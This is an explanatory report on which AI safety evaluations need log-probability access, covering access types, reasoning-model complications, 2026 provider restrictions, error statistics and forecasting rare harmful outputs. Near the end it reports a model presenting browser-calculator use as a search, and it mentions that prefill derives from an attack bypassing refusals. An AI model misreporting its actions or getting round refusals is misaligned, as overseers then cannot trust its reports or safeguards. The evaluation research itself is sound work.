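# Which AI safety evaluations need log-probability access

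## Log-probabilities and the kinds of access that expose them

A large language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, then picks one. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. Most of the interfaces through which companies sell access to their models return only the text, but some also return log-probabilities.

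The difference matters for safety evaluations, which try to establish what a model can do or how it behaves, for example how often it helps with a dangerous request. The simplest method is to generate many replies and count how many show the behavior. Several evaluations use the model's probabilities instead, either because one probability can replace thousands of replies or because the evaluation concerns a text that the model would almost never write on its own. The leading commercial providers now withhold these probabilities for their newest models, partly because outsiders can use them to reconstruct information that a provider wants to keep secret. Which evaluations still work, and with what drawbacks, depends on how a model computes its probabilities and which of them an interface returns.

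### From logits to the probability of a text

Short, common words are usually single tokens, and longer ones break into several. For example, "computation" may break into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*).

For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. A function named the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of picking token i as

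P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Log-probabilities, on their definition, are the logarithms of these values at T = 1.

If a toy vocabulary has four tokens with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 11.475. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, whose logarithms are −0.440, −1.440, −2.440 and −3.440. Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, 2.440. Converting logits to log-probabilities therefore loses only this constant, which doesn't affect what the model writes. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which raises the first token's probability to 0.865 and lowers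 the last token's to 0.002. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

By the chain rule, the probability of a longer text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives "com" a probability of 0.02 after some prompt, "put" 0.5 after "com", and "ation" 0.3 after "comput", the probability of "computation" is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003. In natural logarithms the product becomes a sum, −3.912 − 0.693 − 1.204 = −5.809, and exp(−5.809) is again 0.003.

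Logarithms are almost necessary for long texts because the probabilities are so small. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-probability of −138.6, or a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹. That exact reply would practically never appear in a sample, but the model can compute its log-probability in a single pass over the text. Much of what evaluators gain from log-probabilities is the ability to measure replies that are too rare to observe by sampling.

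But evaluators seldom care about one exact text. They usually want the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled reply to a given prompt shows the behaviour under test. This is the sum of the probabilities of every text that would count as the behaviour. A model can agree to a harmful request in many different wordings, so the log-probability of any one of them gives only a lower bound on the total, often one too low to be useful. Log-probabilities are most useful when the behaviour is a single token or a short fixed string, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

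Log-probabilities from a commercial service fluctuate between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that the log-probability of a given token varied around its average. They attribute this to servers that process requests in batches, where one customer's request affects the arithmetic of another's, and to differences in the hardware that handles successive requests. An evaluator who needs precision has to average repeated readings.

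Providers may also define log-probabilities differently. In March 2026, Cerebras, a company that runs open models on its own chips, changed its interface to compute them from the model's raw output, before temperature scaling (Cerebras, 2026). The difference is easy to overlook but can be large. In the toy vocabulary at temperature 0.5, the first token's log-probability is −0.440 before scaling and −0.145 after it.

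### What each kind of access returns

Bucknall and Trager sort access into five families: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data. Log-probabilities belong to the first family, which Bucknall and Trager divide into basic sampling, logits and probabilities, and control over the sampling algorithm. Judging individual evaluations requires a finer list, because two interfaces that both offer log-probabilities can differ considerably in what they let an evaluator compute.

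*Text-only access* is permission to send prompts and read the generated text. Each reply is one draw from the model's distribution, so an evaluator has to estimate probabilities by counting. The word "computation" in the example above would turn up about once in 333 draws. The counts also reflect any change the provider makes to the distribution before drawing from it. One common change is top-p sampling. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* explains that this method keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen value and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.95, the toy vocabulary loses its fourth token, so an evaluator would never see it in any number of draws, even though the model gives it a probability of 3.2%. This may happen in practice. A contributor to an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reports that OpenAI used to fix top-p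 at 0.98 on some GPT-5 models and returned an error for any other value. That is one developer's account, but an evaluator with text-only access would be unlikely to notice such a cut.

*Temperature control* lets the evaluator sharpen or flatten the distribution, but the output is still text. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which helps in finding rare behaviour. However, calculating the rate at normal temperature from those samples requires the probabilities, which the interface does not return.

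*Logit bias* adds a chosen number to a token's logit before the model picks a token. Adding b multiplies the odds of that token against all the others by exp(b). An evaluator who sees only text can therefore measure a small probability indirectly, by raising the bias until the token appears in half of the draws. The token's original odds are then exp(−b). In the toy vocabulary, the fourth token reaches even odds at a bias of about 3.41, so its original odds are exp(−3.41), or 0.033, which converts to the correct probability of 0.032. The method measures one token at one position, so it is of little use for longer behaviours. It also requires a model that accepts logit bias. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. The unofficial notes *OpenAI chat completions*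 list logit bias among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject.

*Prefill* access lets an evaluator write the start of the model's reply, and the interface returns the model's continuation. An evaluator can use it to skip an improbable opening and study what follows, for instance whether a model that has begun to comply keeps complying. The result is conditional on that opening, so estimating the overall rate of a behavior also requires the opening's probability.

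An interface that exposes *log-probabilities of generated tokens* returns each token with the log-probability the model gave it. In Google's implementation, one setting turns these values on and a second requests *top-k log-probabilities*, which cover the k most likely candidates at each step, with k from 1 to 20. The list shows alternatives to the generated token, which matters because, as Google Cloud points out, the chosen token need not be the most likely one. The interface does not return the probability of a token outside the top k, but an evaluator can bound it. It cannot exceed the smallest listed probability, or what remains after the listed probabilities are added up. With k = 2 in the toy vocabulary, the listed probabilities are 0.644 and 0.237, so neither missing token can have a probability above 0.119. Such a bound can show that an answer is unlikely, but not whether its probability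 is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

*Scoring supplied text* means getting the log-probabilities of a text that the evaluator supplies, without the model generating anything. The evaluator sends a prompt together with, say, a page of a book or a specific harmful reply, and the interface returns the log-probability of each token in that text, given the tokens before it.

Permission to get log-probabilities for text the user specifies is different from permission to see them for generated tokens, though discussions of "log-probability access" often blur the two. If the model answers the earlier prompt with "computer", the evaluator sees values for "com", "put" and "er", and "ation" appears at best among the alternatives. An evaluator who can see values only for generated tokens and their alternatives can't score a chosen text unless the model happens to write it, which is extremely unlikely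 for the 200-token reply. Bucknall and Trager make the same distinction in a footnote, separating requests for the values of user-specified tokens from requests for the values of generated tokens and the top n tokens.

Server software can also limit which log-probabilities a user can get. One example is Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's server program for open models. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the company's forum, a request needs one extra field to get log-probabilities for generated tokens. Getting them for prompt tokens requires another field and a special option that the operator sets when starting the server. A user of someone else's server can't set that option, so they can get log-probabilities for prompt tokens only if the operator has enabled it.

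Prefill and top-k log-probabilities together offer a partial workaround. The evaluator places the first token of the text in the model's reply, looks up the second in the list of candidates, adds it to the reply, and repeats this for each remaining token. The method needs one request per token and fails at the first token that isn't in the list. It may work for ordinary prose, but it tends to fail for text to which the model assigns low probability, which is often the text evaluators want to measure.

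*Full logits* are the scores for the entire vocabulary at each position, many thousands of numbers per token. They include the tokens that top-k access leaves out. A full list of log-probabilities is just as useful to an evaluator, because log-probabilities preserve every difference between logits. Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that providers show output logits to trusted researchers through dedicated research interfaces. Few services do this, and even Text Generation Inference, which runs models whose weights are public, normally returns only the top candidates.

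*Weights* are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, obtain everything above without other customers' traffic disturbing the values, and study the model's internal computation. A provider can offer or withhold every other item on this list independently. For example, an interface may offer top-k without prefill, or temperature without any probabilities.

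### Why a reasoning model's answer has no single log-probability

The chain rule applies cleanly to a model that answers at once. Most of the newest commercial models are reasoning models, which first write a reasoning trace, often hidden from the user, and then an answer that depends on it. The probability of answer y to prompt x is then a sum over all the traces r that the model might write:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

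An interface that returns log-probabilities for the answer gives only P(y | x, r), the probability of answer y given prompt x and the one reasoning trace r that the model wrote. The overall probability of the answer, P(y | x), is a sum over all possible traces, and there are too many to compute it exactly, even with the weights.

An estimate from a single trace can be badly wrong. Suppose that on some prompt, 95% of traces lead the model to give a bad answer a probability of 0.001, while the other 5% lead it to give the same answer 0.98. The true rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 5%. An evaluator who runs the prompt once and reads the probability of the bad answer has a 95% chance of seeing 0.1%, about a fiftieth of the true rate, and a 5% chance of seeing 98%, about twenty times the true rate.

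Averaging over many traces corrects the estimate if the evaluator averages the probabilities, since their mean converges on 5%. The mean of the log-probabilities, converted back, converges on 0.14%, because very low probabilities have large negative logarithms that pull the mean down. Even with the correct average, a sample of 20 traces has a 36% chance of including none of the dangerous kind, and it takes 59 traces to bring that chance below 5%.

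At that point the log-probabilities have lost most of their advantage. An evaluator with text-only access could run the same traces and count how often the bad answer appears. In this example, the variance per run is 0.0475 from counting and 0.0455 from reading the probability, so reading the probability needs only about 4% fewer runs. The difference is small because the trace has already settled the answer in nearly every case, and the final probability adds almost nothing to the text. If every trace instead left the bad answer with a 5% probability, one reading would be exact and counting would need hundreds of runs. How much a reasoning model weakens the measure therefore depends on how much of the decision happens inside the trace, and evaluators cannot assume that this amount is small for a model they have not tested.

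Access to the trace's own log-probabilities does not solve the problem. Some hosts of open models provide them, including Cerebras, whose *Change log* describes where the values for reasoning tokens appear in a response. Adding these to the answer's log-probabilities gives the joint probability of that trace and that answer, which is still only one term of the sum over possible traces. Switching reasoning off gives the answer's probability directly, but only for a model that answers without reasoning first, which is not the behaviour that users of the reasoning model will see.

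### What commercial interfaces returned in late 2026

OpenAI restricts log-probabilities according to a setting called reasoning effort. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers moving to that family of models, instructs them to remove requests for log-probabilities, temperature and top-p whenever reasoning effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", so an evaluator can still request log-probabilities from them, but only by testing the model without its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none". The 3 September entry on GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that the model supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, and the entry for them does not mention log-probabilities, so the restriction probably still applies.

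A contributor to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the policy to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The contributor also claims that, even on older models, OpenAI altered the returned values to hide special tokens and tokens from below the top twenty. Developers can easily check the date, but the claim about altered values is conjecture. Still, users of a commercial interface see only the log-probabilities the provider chooses to report.

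Official support for log-probabilities also doesn't guarantee that requests for them will work. Developers in the thread about GPT-5.2 tested several models with reasoning effort set to "none" and got log-probabilities for the generated tokens from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more alternatives per position crashed on all of these except GPT-5.1, which returned five. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned twenty, but GPT-5.4-mini still failed. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer shows that GPT-5.1 returns an empty list when the request requires an answer in a fixed machine-readable format, while the older GPT-4.1 returns values. The developer wanted the log-probabilities for classification, where that format is convenient. These are user reports about software that changes weekly, so some of the faults may be gone. Evaluators should still test the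 exact combination of settings before designing a study around it.

Google withdrew log-probabilities from Gemini 3 models that had previously returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users describe requests to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro that succeeded one day and failed the next with a message that the model does not support log-probabilities. A later reply in J_Kvt's thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* said that this was working as intended and that models numbered 3.X no longer return them. The evidence for Gemini 4 is indirect. The October entry on Gemini 4 Argon in Google's API changelog (Google, 2026) does not indicate that the feature has returned. A developer also reports, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, that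 Google's newer interface lacks the fields for requesting log-probabilities.

J_Kvt found that log-probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google is phasing that model out. Since 18 September, Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before. Releasebot, a service that collects release notices, reports in *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) that on 1 December Google announced the models' deprecation, together with automatic routing of requests. This routing is awkward for evaluators because their scripts may keep running against a different model.

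Google also deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in July 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for these settings. It raises no error, so a script that sets temperature to zero to get the most likely answer will receive ordinary random samples instead. The same notes list a new rule that depends on the role of the last turn in a request, which is the part prefill relies on.

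Anthropic's interface for its Claude models offers no log-probabilities at all.

Access to log-probabilities varies more outside the three largest providers. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to more than sixty providers. They sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) and got valid responses from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for log-probabilities, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure returned five values per token, xAI eight, and the others twenty. The 164 endpoints included every available xAI model, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The 23% figure therefore overstates how often evaluators can get log-probabilities from closed models. The interface hardly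 matters for open-weight models, since a laboratory with enough hardware can run them itself.

When OpenAI and Google return log-probabilities, they return them only for the model's output, not for text that the evaluator supplies. Evaluations that need to score supplied text have therefore lost more access than the survey's 23% figure suggests.

### Four verdicts

The effect of a text-only interface on an evaluation depends on how the best procedure with log-probabilities compares with the best one without them. There are four possible verdicts.

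An evaluation is *unaffected* if it uses only text, or if log-probabilities would save too little to matter, as with the 4% in the reasoning example. Many evaluations are unaffected. Bucknall and Trager concluded from interviews and a review of published research that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, though they warned that this might not hold for future models.

It is *possible at higher cost* if an evaluator can estimate the same quantity to the same accuracy by sampling more replies and counting. An interface that scores supplied text gives the probability of "computation" in the earlier example, 0.003, in one request. Estimating it by counting, with a standard error of a tenth of its value, takes about 33,000 replies, which is still feasible for an evaluator.

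An evaluation is *possible only with a weaker test* if the substitute measures something else, or detects the same thing less reliably, and taking more samples does not fix this. For example, an evaluator might read probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off as a stand-in for the model that users get with reasoning on. A report can mislead readers by presenting the substitute's result under the name of the original quantity.

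It is *ruled out* if no procedure that reads text can produce a usable estimate within any budget an evaluator could have. The log-probability of that 200-token reply is a clear case under text-only access. Adding prefill alone would change the verdict, because an evaluator could then place the first part of the reply and count how often the right token came next. With 100 draws at each of the 200 positions, this would take 20,000 short generations and recover the value of −138.6 with a standard error of about 1.4. The verdict therefore depends on the evaluator's permissions and the size of the effect, and the same task can move from *higher cost* to *ruled out* as the behaviour it measures becomes rarer.

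## Measuring average pass rates and behaviour rates

Many safety evaluations produce a single average. In a capability test, an evaluator might ask a model 300 virology questions and report the share it answers correctly. In a propensity test, the evaluator might describe 300 situations, offer several courses of action in each, and report how often the model picks one its developers would not want. On each question, the model has some probability of giving the correct or unwanted answer, and the evaluator wants the average of those probabilities. Log-probabilities give each one directly, but an evaluator with text-only access has to estimate them by checking whether each sampled reply gives that answer.

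### Scoring a single question

An evaluator with log-probability access prompts the model with the question and its lettered options, asks for only the letter, and requests one token with top-k log-probabilities. Suppose the right answer is B, and the returned values convert to probabilities of 0.62 for B, 0.05 for A, 0.08 for C, 0.05 for D and 0.20 for the word "The". The question's score is 0.62, the probability of B. In a propensity test, the evaluator uses the probability of the unwanted option's letter instead.

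Other scoring rules give different scores from the same probabilities. Some evaluators divide B's probability by the total for the four letters, which gives 0.775. Others award a full point because B is the most likely letter. Evaluators need to state which rule they used, since 0.62, 0.775 and 1 are all defensible scores for this question.

Without log-probabilities, the evaluator sends the same prompt K times, reads each reply and calculates the share that chose B. Replies that open with "The" count towards whichever letter they later name. If half of them name B, the share approaches 0.72 as K grows, which is also the rate a user would see.

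### Error from the questions and error from the replies

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on question i is then

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's true probability of a counted answer and εᵢ is the luck of one particular reply. A reply scores 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its variance for a given question is x(1 − x). By the law of total variance, the average over n questions has variance

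(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]) / n

The first term comes from the choice of questions, and the second comes from sampling one reply to each. Reading the probability replaces sᵢ with xᵢ and removes the second term.

Miller works through the case where x is uniform between 0 and 1, so that the test has as many hard questions as easy ones. The mean of x is then 1/2 and the mean of x² is 1/3. The question term is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the sampling term is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Together they make 1/4, of which next-token probabilities remove two thirds. Averaging K replies per question instead divides the sampling term by K. For a test of 300 questions, this gives:

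| Method | Requests | Variance per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reply per question | 300 | 0.250 | 0.029 |
| 2 replies | 600 | 0.167 | 0.024 |
| 4 replies | 1,200 | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| 10 replies | 3,000 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| 100 replies | 30,000 | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| Next-token probabilities | 300 | 0.083 | 0.017 |

Sampling ten replies per question removes nine tenths of the variance that log-probabilities would remove. With 300 questions, the 95% interval is ±3.6 percentage points, compared with ±3.3 using log-probabilities and ±5.7 using a single reply per question. Writing more questions works even better where possible, since 900 questions with one reply each give the same precision as 300 questions with log-probabilities.

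Replies to the same question are correlated, so an evaluator who treats all 3,000 replies as independent will report a standard error of 0.009, half the correct value. Miller recommends averaging the replies to each question, then computing the standard error across those averages. Similar questions cause a related problem, which log-probabilities don't solve. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times larger. Safety tests with hundreds of questions generated from a few templates can have the same problem.

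The two-thirds figure depends on difficulty being spread uniformly. If a model shows a behaviour with probability 2% on every question, all the variance comes from sampling, and log-probabilities remove all of it. If the model always passes half the questions and always fails the rest, log-probabilities remove none of the variance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate does not show how success probabilities vary across tasks. That variation can matter more than the average. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task will solve about 88% of them within 20 attempts, while a model that always solves the same tenth will still have solved only 10%.

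Sampling noise matters more when evaluators compare two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls from about 13 points with one reply per question to about 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, it would be about 6.6 with log-probabilities.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the standard error due to the questions and that due to sampling across many pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the question part was typically less than half the sampling part. It was about a sixth when two training runs from the same starting point were compared on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, ten replies per question are too few, because they leave the total standard error at about twice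 the minimum set by the questions. Next-token probabilities could not have removed the sampling noise, since these tests call for long solutions. Wang's data also cover only tests of correctness, and the ratio may differ for refusals or deception.

Miller advises against reducing sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model give nearly the same answer every time. In a true/false test with uniform probabilities, this turns every x above one half into 1 and every x below into 0. The sampling term vanishes, but the question term triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. If x runs from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average also shifts, from 2/3 to 3/4. Wang found the same tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 made the questions the larger source of noise and left the total about the same.

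The verdict for ordinary pass rates is therefore *possible at higher cost*, though the extra cost is modest and can be zero. Models tend to favour particular answer letters, so careful evaluators present each question with its options in several orders. Testing ten orders takes ten requests per question even with log-probabilities, and the same ten requests give a text-only evaluator ten replies.

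Outside evaluators may have little time for repeated sampling. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 before release. They argue that log-probabilities could partly make up for short access, because evaluators would need fewer samples for the same precision. This argument is weak for multiple-choice tests, where collecting 3,000 one-letter replies takes little time unless the provider sets tight rate limits. It would be stronger for tests with long replies, but the score on those tests can't be read from the probability of a single token.

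### When the first token is not the answer

Miller restricts the next-token method to tests that the model answers without reasoning first. If a model does reason first, one measurement of its next-token probabilities reflects only the reasoning trace it wrote that time. An agent that calls tools and responds to the results has no single answer token to measure. Even when a model answers immediately, its first token may not match its final answer.

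Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the answer in the model's full text. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 opinion-survey questions on public issues, each with the options in ten different orders, and extracted the full-text answers with a classifier that was 99% accurate on held-out replies. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Asking the model to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most models but did not remove it.

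Refusals caused much of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer about half the survey questions, but its first-token probabilities still ranked the answer letters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject. An evaluator who used only the letter probabilities would have recorded moral judgements that the model never expressed. Such an error could change the conclusion of a propensity test.

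Average accuracy can hide mismatches between a model's first-token answers and its text answers. On MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 model had a mismatch rate of 51.4%, and its accuracy was 41.0% from text and 34.9% from first tokens. One Mistral model had a mismatch rate of 15.1%, but its two accuracy figures were only 0.8 points apart because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled. Only a question-by-question comparison would have revealed that mismatch. These models are old, and the mismatch rate was lower in larger Llama 2 models, so current models may well do better. Evaluators can check by generating full replies to a sample of the questions before they rely on the probabilities.

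Prefilling the start of a model's reply can make its first-token predictions more accurate. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by starting the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and reading the next token. This helps when a model would otherwise open with a preamble, or with a phrase such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like a choice of A. Across eight open models and 14 benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma-2-9B went from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU, though prompt instructions alone took it to 70.2%. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, prompt instructions lowered the score from 65.1% to 58.1%, while prefill raised it to 66.0%.

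The fix requires both prefill and log-probabilities, and it suits capability tests better than propensity tests. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted it from an attack that bypasses models' refusals. Prefill starts the answer for a model that would have refused, so the result shows which option the model is most likely to choose when it has to pick one, but no longer measures how often it refuses. A text-only evaluator avoids the problem by reading what the model wrote.

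### Forecasting before the pass rate leaves zero

A pass rate gives little warning of an ability that is just emerging. Suppose three successive models solve a task with probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. If each model makes 100 attempts, all three will most likely have a pass rate of zero, although the probability has grown a hundredfold. If the task has one right answer, the log-probability of that answer rises from −11.5 to −9.2 to −6.9, and a forecaster can extrapolate the trend to the next model. For a dangerous capability, this early signal gives developers time to prepare safeguards.

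In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested how regularly benchmark scores rise with training computing power. They scored five families of open models, of up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation within a family between a model's score and the computing power used to train it. On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to add up to one over the listed options. Accuracy correlated even less with computing power.

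Their explanation is that accuracy also depends on the wrong options. A model can assign more probability to the right answer and still fail the question because a wrong option gained more. A smooth curve for the right answer's probability is therefore a good sign of progress, but it isn't enough to predict the future pass rate. The method also needs more access than multiple-choice scoring. A right answer with a probability of one in 100,000 will often fall outside the top 20 tokens, and if it is longer than one token, the evaluator needs log-probabilities for text they supply.

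Massive resampling measures the pass rate itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled replies to each question until one or two passed an automatic check, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Their estimate, PassUntil, is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted a curve to the smaller ones and predicted the largest. The curve has the form

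pass rate ≈ exp(−c·N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% for the largest model in one series, and the actual rate was 5.990%.

That was the best of four predictions. The same procedure was off by 1.7% on a task about dates, 2.9% on HumanEval with the other series, and 19% on a task of guessing films from emoji. It also needed log-probabilities, because Hu and colleagues used the model's loss on the correct answer for questions too hard to yield enough passes. A simpler fit to the average pass rates, without the loss, predicted 6.55% in the first case, an error of about 9%. They say the loss would be unnecessary with enough sampling, which is right in principle, but their own budget did not allow that much.

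Some abilities also did not follow the curve. On five of eight tasks that asked models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, progress accelerated as models got larger, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues also exclude multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%, and the noise from guessing hides small gains. Their method therefore replaces log-probabilities only for tasks that a model cannot pass by luck and that a program can grade with little compute.

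Current tests of dangerous capabilities often involve agents, and each attempt may take many steps. At a success rate of 0.1%, an evaluator needs 1,000 full runs on average to see one success. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) examines two shortcuts. One, the milestone method, splits a task into stages, starts the agent at each stage in turn and multiplies the success rates. If each of three stages succeeds 10% of the time, the overall rate is 0.1%. Making 100 attempts at each stage gives a rough estimate of that rate, whereas 300 full runs would show no success about three times in four.

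The milestone method was compared with 100 full runs on each of ten tasks. It worked when the graders required the agent to pass every stage in order. When only the final answer counted, the true success rate lay outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low because agents had found routes that skipped the planned stages. The other shortcut did worse. In it, a human expert chooses among several possible next steps, ranked by the probability the model gives them, and the estimated success rate is then lowered to account for the help. Each step at least halves the estimate, even when the expert takes the model's first choice, so an agent that never fails a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of at most one in 1,024. Because both methods underestimate success, they make a dangerous agent look safer than it is.

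Log-probabilities can also help estimate agents' success rates, though simply averaging them works poorly. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested 100 open-weight models without running them as agents. They measured the log-probability each model assigned to every action in 500 recorded runs of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They then predicted each model's success rate from the results of the other 99. Predictions from a model's average log-probability had a correlation of only 0.20 with actual success. Predictions based on which actions the model gave high probability in which situations reached 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. On a set of web-browsing tasks, however, size alone did better.

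Evaluators can't apply the technique to the leading closed models because it requires scoring supplied text. It also relies on other models whose success rates are already known, so it is better at comparing a new model with its peers than at predicting an ability that none of them has. For closed agents, evaluators can only repeat full runs or use the milestone method, which is biased downward. The verdict remains *possible at higher cost*, but the extra cost is no longer modest when the success rate is near zero, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to that rate.

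## Forecasting rare harmful outputs at deployment scale

The number of samples needed to measure a rate near zero also limits tests for rare harmful replies, which matter at deployment scale. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a hundred million messages would happen about 25 times a day, but an evaluation with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss it.

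### What plain sampling can measure

If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of finding none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np reaches 3. So an evaluator who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect.

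Estimating the rate of harmful replies takes far more samples than bounding it. If each of n replies is harmful with probability p, the number of harmful replies has mean np and standard deviation about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 harmful replies, and therefore about 100/p replies in total.

| True rate | Harmless replies needed to rule out a rate this high (3/p) | Replies needed for a 10% standard error (100/p) | Failures per day in 2.5 billion messages |
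|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 250 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion | 25 |

When the true rate of a harmful output is far below 1/n, a sample of n outputs can't show how far below it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the observed share will almost always be zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

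*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models at the scale of a million replies, using mathematics problems generated from templates. For models that never failed, the paper reports an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate, a little above 3/n because it uses a 99% interval. Harm is harder to grade than mathematics answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and the true rate of harm is one in a million, the grader raises about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

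OpenAI has taken plain sampling about as far as anyone. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut recent ChatGPT conversations off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Their search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic used about 700,000 samples and could reliably find only those that occurred more than once in 35,000 samples. This limit is much higher than 3/n because they assumed that the search would notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. For measuring behaviours in general, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in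 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million samples.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. However, Williams and colleagues underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which more samples would not fix.

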